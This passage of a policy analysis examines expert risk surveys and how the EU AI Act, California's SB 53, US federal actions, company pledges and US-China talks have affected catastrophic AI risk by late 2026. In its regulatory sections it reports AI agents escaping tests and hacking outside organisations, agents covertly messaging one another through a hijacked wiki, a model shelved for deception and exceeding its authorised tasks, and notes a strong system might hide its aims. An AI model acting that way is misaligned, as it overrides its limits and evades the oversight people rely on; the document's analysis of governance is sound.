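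The scenario also combined what governments do with what organisations do. An expert might expect most of the improvement to come from companies fixing their products to keep customers, with no new law. The ten-point fall for dangerous capabilities therefore isn't the panel's estimate of what regulation would achieve.

The largest falls also don't necessarily show where mitigations would work best. If an expert takes 45% off every estimate, a 20% risk falls by nine percentage points and a 6% risk by less than three, even though the expert thinks both are equally easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish this effect from real differences in how tractable the risks are. Comparing proportional falls removes most of the problem, and four of the five risks in the table then look similar.

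Competition is the exception, with a fall of 58%. The difference could easily be due to the particular experts who answered, since the 95% interval for the starting figure runs from 12% to 21.6%. Still, it would make sense for experts to think that rules help most with competition, as the race model implies.

A more basic problem is that asking someone for two estimates invites two different answers. An expert who has just given 15% for business as usual can tell that the researchers expect a different number for a world with mitigations. Repeating 15% would imply that all practical efforts are useless. The estimates fell for all 24 risks, and Saeri and colleagues found that each fall was statistically significant. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the survey's format produced part of the fall.

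Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning each expert to only one scenario and comparing the two groups, or by including a measure that nobody has reason to think would work. If estimates fell for that measure too, the size of the drop would show roughly how much to subtract from the drops for the other measures. The same problem affects the epidemic study, although its scenarios described how the safeguards would work, which gave experts more to base their answers on.

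The estimates also depend on who answered the survey. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and perhaps most worried about the risks they study. Only 4% of those who gave an employer worked at a frontier AI company. More than half of the panel claimed expertise in governance failures, so many may already have had firm views about policy.

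A survey can only measure what experts believe, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. Some of the experts' comments on misalignment were much less hopeful than the average fall of eight points suggests. One thought that pragmatic measures would reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount", and another pointed out that there was no unified theory of how AI systems come to have goals. Others doubted that AI systems had goals of their own. If they are right, misalignment was never much of a danger. The average describes neither their view nor the view that pragmatic measures would barely reduce the risk.

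### Why tournament forecasts are so much lower

Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times higher, but the definitions were very different, since a catastrophe in the tournaments meant the deaths of some 800 million people.

How much of the gap this explains depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. Suppose that the chance of a disaster that kills more than *N* people is

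P(more than N deaths) = k / Nᵃ,

where *k* is a constant and a higher *a* means that very large disasters are rarer. If *a* is 1, a disaster with 800 times as many deaths is 800 times less likely. The Delphi figure of 21.5% then becomes about 0.03%, which is within the tournament range. If *a* is 0.5, the larger disaster is only 28 times less likely, and 21.5% becomes about 0.8%, more than twice the highest tournament figure.

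Nobody knows the value of *a* for AI, or whether the formula fits at all. But the adjustment should probably be larger than this, because a disaster could reach the Delphi threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when they learned that some risks already caused more damage than that every year. If half of the 21.5% came from financial losses and other harms without mass deaths, even an *a* of 0.5 would give about 0.4%, close to the top of the tournament range. Differences in definition could therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the Delphi estimate and the highest tournament estimates, though not necessarily the gap between it and the lowest ones.

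Some of the remaining difference comes from the type of average used. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the institute usually reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%. A few very worried members could keep a panel's mean above 5% even if most experts thought the risk was much smaller. This could also be part of why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

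Estimates also depend on who is asked. The 2022 tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters the same question about extinction, and the experts' median was about eight times higher, so differing definitions can't fully explain why estimates vary. The tournament ended in October 2022, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some forecasters would presumably give higher figures today.

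Comparing the results with a more similar question leaves less of the difference unexplained. Saeri and colleagues cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They describe their results as broadly consistent with such platforms "within an order of magnitude", though estimates of 2% and 20% would also meet that standard.

Over five years, the epidemic study's annual risks of 1.25% and 0.4% come to about 6% and 2%. Both are well below the Delphi panel's 21% and 12% for its weapons-and-cyberattacks category, even though the threshold for an epidemic was only 100,000 deaths. But the Delphi category was broader, since it covered every kind of weapon as well as cyberattacks.

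Even if the low estimates are right, safeguards could save many lives. If mitigations cut the highest tournament estimate by 44%, the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities, the risk would fall from 0.35% to about 0.2%. With 800 million lives at stake, that is more than a million fewer expected deaths. But the same percentage reduction may not apply. Measures that stop an amateur from ordering DNA might do little against a hostile state or an AI system that no longer obeys anyone, and those may be the most likely causes of a disaster on that scale.

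## What AI laws and company commitments have changed so far

Surveys record what experts expect safeguards to do. By late 2026, governments and companies had adopted enough safeguards to allow a more direct check of their effects. Useful questions about each measure are what it requires, what developers did differently, what they would probably have done anyway, and whether the difference could affect the risk of catastrophe.

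The hardest part of measuring a law's effect is working out what developers would have done without it. Suppose five of ten developers test for dangerous abilities before a law requires it, and eight do so a year afterwards. The law seems to have added three, but if two of those three would have started testing anyway, it added only one. This comparison can also understate the law's effect, because companies prepare for laws in advance. If four of the original five began testing because they expected the law, it accounts for those four as well.

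### Europe's AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They must also report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which Bengio helped draft, explains how to comply. Most leading Western companies signed it (Euronews, 2026). Meta didn't, but it still has to obey the Act.

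The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, which is less than the $5 billion a developer gained by skipping six months of tests in an earlier example. A 3% fine could cancel that gain only if the company's revenue exceeded $167 billion and the Commission was certain to catch it.

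Experts disagree about whether the Commission can do more than fine providers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can't restrict them from the European market. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups list market removal among the Commission's powers. Article 93 of the Act supports a position between these two, since the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. A provider willing to pay the fine might therefore keep selling its model, at least for a while.

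The clearest change so far is that the EU's AI Office can demand information from AI companies. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations in the summer, both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Companies could once ignore such questions without penalty, but a lawyer told The Next Web that they now risk a fine for refusing to answer, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of their models.

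The duty to report incidents has a weaker record. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company's leadership knew weeks before saying anything publicly. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report in another case, known as RubyGems.

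OpenAI may not have broken the law in either case, because the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The code of practice gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki takeover did no measurable damage, so it had no obvious deadline. But secret coordination between agents is the kind of early warning that a regulator worried about loss of control needs.

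Some of the companies' cooperation would probably have happened without the threat of fines. OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. DIGITAL SME, which represents small European technology firms, notes that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. In June, after months of requests, Anthropic agreed to let the EU examine its Mythos model. The Commission could not fine anyone until August, so Anthropic may have acted out of goodwill or to prepare for enforcement. It is similarly unclear why twelve companies issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025, after the EU had adopted the Act but before anyone could enforce it.

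The Commission may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. The AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in August, so it has little more than one safety specialist for each. The open letter criticizes the most demanding duties for depending on what providers declare about themselves.

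Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The EU AI Act has therefore given regulators more information, but there is no public record yet of the Commission using its new powers to make a frontier developer change how it trains, tests or releases a model.

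### Models that are still in testing

Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. How much the Act can do about loss of control may depend on whether this exemption covers these incidents.

OpenAI could argue that it didn't violate the EU AI Act's duties because they never applied to the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said this was an internal research model that it never released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research before release.

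But the exemption expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is operating outside the laboratory. Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. DIGITAL SME adds that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for at least that model.

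*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which predates the incidents, argues more broadly that a company can fall under the Act by using an AI system internally, without selling it to anyone. It also argues that a separate exemption for scientific research covers only systems that a provider trains and uses for that purpose alone. On this reading, a company that also let its staff use an unreleased model for everyday programming could not rely on the exemption.

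The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

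If a company finds that its new model readily escapes from tests and decides to use it only for research, a wide exemption would free the company from the duties to assess the model's risks and report incidents, even though the model is more dangerous than others it sells. A very narrow exemption could discourage safety research. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, and they might do less of this if every experiment carried the duties of a commercial launch. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by exempting small experiments while requiring companies to contain their most capable models and report any escape.

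### California's transparency law and its suit against OpenAI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Huxiu notes that compute used in later retraining counts towards this total. The threshold is 100 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

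SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Saeri and colleagues set their thresholds 100 times higher for financial damage and 20,000 times higher for deaths. A company that follows the law might therefore prevent many disasters without preventing any that would count as catastrophic in their study.

Most leading companies already published safety plans, so the plans changed little, but SB 53 adds a penalty for ignoring them. Previously, a developer that had promised to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons could quietly drop the test when it fell behind a rival. Now the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is little for a company that could gain billions by releasing a model early, and companies may promise less because they must now keep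 their promises, as Dickens feared. The penalty probably influences companies more through bad publicity than through the amount.

SB 53 deals with companies' internal use of their models more directly than the AI Act does. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether writing them has led a company to change anything. The state's first public overview of incident reports is not due until 2027.

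The law's definition of an incident also leaves out some escapes. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but an escape that hurts nobody generally counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably dispute whether many of this year's escapes qualified.

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If California wins, developers will have to consider liability for harm that begins in a test, regardless of how the EU interprets its exemption.

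The suit came too late to cause the changes OpenAI made in the summer. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stopped developing and testing its advanced models for two weeks, improved security and monitored the models more strictly. Fear of being sued may have contributed, but so may embarrassment, pressure from customers and a wish to avoid another attack.

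Lawsuits like this could also make companies more secretive. DIGITAL SME observed that almost everything known about the attack came from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues warned that developers have a reason to disclose less if they expect their own accounts to be used as evidence against them. A duty to report counters this secrecy only if hiding an incident costs more than admitting it. Suppose admitting an incident would expose a developer to $100 million in damages, while hiding it would risk the same damages plus a $1 million penalty if the truth came out. If the truth comes out half the time, hiding the incident costs $50.5 million on average, about half as much as admitting it. A much larger penalty, or lower damages for developers that report promptly, would remove the incentive to hide incidents.

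### How a voluntary federal scheme came to resemble licensing

The Trump administration had opposed strict AI rules, but its approach changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, the president signed an executive order telling agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers of the strongest models, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

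Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, but the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order laid the basis for a workable system but that the president had failed to make it compulsory.

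Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the whole public lost access. Both models became available again on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

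Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, and had already made the same case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Similarly, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer recalls arguing when Trump signed the order that its voluntary programme would amount to compulsory approval.

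The government used what can fairly be called a licensing power, but without the published standards and appeals process that ordinary licensing has. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August and then declined to publish it. Developers can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether the government applies it equally.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the limited launch of GPT-5.6 replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", which is unusually good evidence of what a developer would otherwise have done. The government's request therefore delayed wide access by about 12 days. Export controls kept Anthropic's models from the public for 19 days. The James Madison Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models for federal testing since 2024, so early government access was less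 of a change.

A delay can give defenders with early access a head start, but 12 days is a short time for a hospital or power company that has to test every update. The delay would also help mainly against cyberattacks, since the order's benchmark doesn't measure whether a model could help make a biological weapon or resist human control.

Controlling the launch of GPT-5.6 also did not make OpenAI's own tests safe. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July, the same month the government approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. A rule that applies only at release can stop a dangerous model from reaching customers, but it doesn't prevent one from escaping the company's own computers.

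The federal measures could increase some risks. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, argues that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. If those rivals took fewer precautions, the delay could make a catastrophe more likely, though a pause of two or three weeks would change the race very little. The more serious worry is concentration of power. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but points out that a president using secret criteria could approve a friendly company's model and block its competitor's.

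### What companies have done voluntarily

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models before release and protect their weights from theft. Sixteen companies eventually signed. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored their public conduct against these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

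These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a zero doesn't prove that a company left its model weights unprotected. It might have kept its security arrangements secret to avoid helping thieves. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company might have tested its products even without a commitment, to win customers' trust. The audit mainly shows that outsiders couldn't tell whether many companies had kept their commitments.

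A stronger case came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Company frameworks are meant to lead to this kind of decision, in which a safety test stops a planned launch.

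OpenAI could have cancelled the release for other reasons. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and the EU was already questioning OpenAI about its agents. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the commercial loss was brief. If the successor really was safer, users faced less danger. But cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where a loss of control could also begin.

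On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more ambitious proposal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that safeguards are adequate. Companies would measure ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

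The proposal fits the race model, because a shared limit would not make any company fall behind in the race. It hasn't changed anyone's behaviour yet, though. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan argues that perplexity, the proposed measure, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Companies could also respond to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Two models might then have the same perplexity even though only one could carry out a long cyberattack alone, and the limit would treat them as equally safe.

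### Why six weeks may shrink to a few days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is a better example of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause after the July attack.

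In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Two features of the delay make such a small figure plausible.

Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks. When the large run begins in January, it can use methods that researchers didn't have in November, so the company makes up some of the lost time. Other developers also continue as before, and the first dangerous system may be theirs. A simple calculation, much cruder than a forecasting model, shows how these two facts combine:

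postponement = 42 days × share of progress that depends on large training runs × share of the industry that delays them.

Suppose that large runs account for 20% of progress over such a short period, and that Anthropic accounts for 30% of progress at the frontier. The postponement is then 42 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 2.5 days. With the same invented shares, other kinds of pause would achieve more:

| | Large training runs stop | All capabilities research stops |
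|---|---|---|
| **Only Anthropic pauses** | 2.5 days | 12.6 days |
| **Every frontier developer pauses** | 8.4 days | 42 days |

The calculation assumes that companies contribute separately to shared progress. Anthropic's delay would matter more if it were far ahead and others copied its discoveries, but it might not postpone the dangerous system at all if a rival were about to build it anyway.

A delay of a few days can matter if the danger is great. If each year of delay lowered the risk by three percentage points, as in the earlier example of a six-month delay, a 2.5-day delay would lower it by about 0.02 points, preventing about 1.6 million expected deaths. Someone who thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller would estimate about 1,600 deaths prevented.

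The length of the postponement also doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of work made its weights much harder to steal or exposed a flaw in its alignment methods, the benefit could be far larger than the benefit of reaching the same capabilities 2.5 days later. Most of the benefit would come from the postponement itself if the work achieved little. Outsiders could judge how much the work achieved only by seeing which safeguards Anthropic added and testing them.

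Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This commitment covers internal use, which federal release controls don't cover and the AI Act may not cover either. The wait could give staff time to notice dangerous behaviour before they use the model to help build its successor. But Anthropic describes the commitment as an experiment, and no outside body can enforce it.

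## Whether strong rules will be adopted in time and kept

A law or treaty is harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but it helps only if governments adopt it before someone builds the system it is meant to prevent. Surveyed experts mostly doubt that governments will act in time, though some of their answers look dated after events in 2026.

### What experts expect of governments

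*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study for RAND, an American research organisation. In three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of measure. Their ranking was nearly the reverse of what Bengio recommends. They thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

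The experts were unsure about both the desirability and the feasibility of most of the measures. Low scores on the two have very different implications. Suppose mandatory audits score 8 out of 10 for desirability and 2 for feasibility, because experts want them but don't think Congress would pass them. If Congress became willing to pass them, audits would move to the top of the list. If the scores were reversed, the total would be the same, but the experts would be advising Congress not to pass audits even if it could.

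The experts grew more doubtful about feasibility between the first round and the last. In a Delphi study this can happen because panelists hear good arguments, or because they drift towards the majority. The news may also have contributed, since the survey began in the month President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. By the end, the panel thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that don't need the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

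The prediction about comprehensive federal measures has been correct so far, and California's law fits the expectation that states would act first. But about 16 months after the survey ended, an administration that disliked AI regulation used export controls against two named models. The panel's judgments about feasibility in early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what a frightened government will do. Its doubts about desirability look better supported, because the administration has kept its criteria secret.

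Foreign policy experts are pessimistic too. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 of them what AI governance would look like in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

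The 5% is the share of respondents who expected institutions to keep up with AI, not the probability that they will. If all 350 had put that probability at 30%, none would have expected it, and the result would have been 0%. Keeping up with AI is also a demanding standard. A regulator could fall years behind on chatbots in schools and still stop the few training runs that worry people most.

More than 70% of the respondents named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. This doesn't show how likely they thought change was, because someone who gives strong rules a 10% chance and someone who gives them a 90% chance could both give that answer.

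The respondents also thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules. Such an agreement could cover most of the danger if only a few actors can develop frontier AI, but it would leave out most developers if dozens can. Of the respondents, 46% expected only a few actors to have that ability in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have it.

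The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters a narrower question: when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey was the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

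Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also mentioned the EU's new power to request that a provider restrict a model. Others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after it appears.

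Two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models. The institute decided that this didn't count, because the models were already public. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 later that month is harder to classify, because the government requested it but didn't formally order it. So the forecast depends on how the question is worded. It is also weak evidence about strong rules, because a single delay of a few days could count. A working licensing system would probably hold back at least one model, so the chance of having such a system by 2030 is presumably below 50%.

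The same panel's answers suggest that governments might act before a major AI disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, well below the 50% chance of a release restriction by 2030. The 16% is rough because it comes from multiplying medians. This result is consistent with the CFR survey, since a government may restrict one model without an accident but sign a treaty only after one.

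Whether a rule is adopted in time depends on when the danger comes. The median expert on the institute's panel estimates that, if AI progresses rapidly, the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. About nine-tenths of the century's risk would therefore come after 2030, and a rule adopted in 2034 could still prevent most of it. But this assumes that a disaster in 2040 would come from a system built around then. If a developer loses control of a system in 2029 and the consequences take a decade to unfold, a rule adopted in 2034 would be five years too late to prevent the loss of control.

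### Whether a crisis would bring agreement

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that agreement will have to wait for a crisis. Writing for Chatham House, a British think tank, they argue that binding global rules are nearly impossible now. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has no reason to limit them by treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Regulators everywhere have far less money than the companies. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

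A crisis can change this by showing everyone the harm that inaction can cause. It also temporarily concentrates authority, so leaders can overcome opponents who would normally block them. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the stricter Basel III rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which attackers used malicious software to lock computers around the world and demand payment, several countries strengthened their cybersecurity agencies. The opportunity is brief because attention fades and opponents of reform regain influence.

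Chernobyl, another of their precedents, illustrates that governments agree faster when they have less to give up. The reactor exploded in April 1986. By September, states had adopted one convention on warning each other about nuclear accidents and another on helping afterwards, and the first came into force in October. Neither required anyone to build a safer reactor. States didn't adopt a convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. After an AI crisis, governments might similarly agree within months on a duty to report incidents, but only years later, if at all, on a limit on training.

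We can't estimate from these precedents how often a crisis leads to strong rules, because we would also have to count the crises that changed nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that there are some. There has since been a small test involving AI. In the four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI, the United States and China agreed to talk, and a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris, but none of this created a binding international rule. The attack killed nobody, though, and a deadly one might have had more effect.

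A more serious weakness is that the first crisis might be the catastrophe. A warning shot prevents a catastrophe only if it comes first, governments respond with strong rules in time, and the rules work. So

risk reduction = P(catastrophe) × *w* × *a* × *e*,

where *w* is the chance that a warning shot comes early enough, *a* is the chance that governments then adopt strong rules in time, and *e* is the share of catastrophes that the rules would prevent. All of these refer to worlds that were otherwise heading for catastrophe. If the original risk is 10%, *w* is 70%, *a* is 40% and *e* is 50%, waiting for a crisis lowers the risk by 1.4 percentage points. If *w* is only 20%, the reduction is 0.4 points.

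The value of *w* probably differs a lot between threats. Clumsy attempts at misuse are likely to come before a skilled one, because there are more amateurs than experts. Loss of control is harder to judge. This year's escapes show that weaker systems can give warnings, but a system strong enough to win a conflict with humanity might have reason to hide its aims until it was ready. People planning to seize power with AI would try to give no warning. A crisis could even help them, because the emergency powers that let leaders overcome vetoes can also remove checks on those leaders.

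Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about this too. Some expected that warning events would lead to protective rules before any AI disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving national AI institutes authority to respond to emergencies. They also recommend ways to shut models down, and private channels between governments like the Cold War hotlines. In the example above, preparation that raised *a* from 40% to 60% would increase the reduction in risk from 1.4 to 2.1 points, but it would not make the warning shot more likely to come first.

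Chatham House suggests leaving the hardest parts of this plan, which are enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty, until governments approve a treaty and bring it into force. That would make it easier to start drafting, and some steps, such as extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, may need no new treaty. But an AI treaty is most likely to fail on enforcement, and leaders would have to settle that during the crisis, perhaps in a few weeks, while blaming one another for what had happened.

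### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, met repeatedly in 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards that would keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general and not only for systems far more capable than people.

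An incident channel could help if an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese military network. China might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Through a working channel, American officials could explain within minutes that nobody had ordered it and help to stop the agent. The channel would reduce the risk of war but not of escapes, and the explanation would help only if China believed it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

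Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not what the word meant. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such limits may slow Chinese developers, but they could also make Chinese officials suspect that any treaty limiting computing power was another way to preserve the American lead.

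The most specific commitment concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. An officer who spends two seconds approving each target that a program suggests would count as involved. Even a stricter promise would be hard to check, because the satellites used to count missiles can't show whether a person or a program chose the target.

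As the two governments have described them, none of these commitments limits how a company trains or tests a frontier model. They are still a start, because MIRI's plan for a halt begins with governments sharing information, and the CFR's respondents thought these two countries offered the best route to binding commitments.

### The Paris Call

A wider group met in Paris on 9 November at the invitation of President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, with the list still open. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists. According to Stanciuc's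 *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussions.

The most useful promise is that developers who signed will install ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", because the EU's AI Act may not fully cover systems that are still inside the company. The signatories also promised to publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

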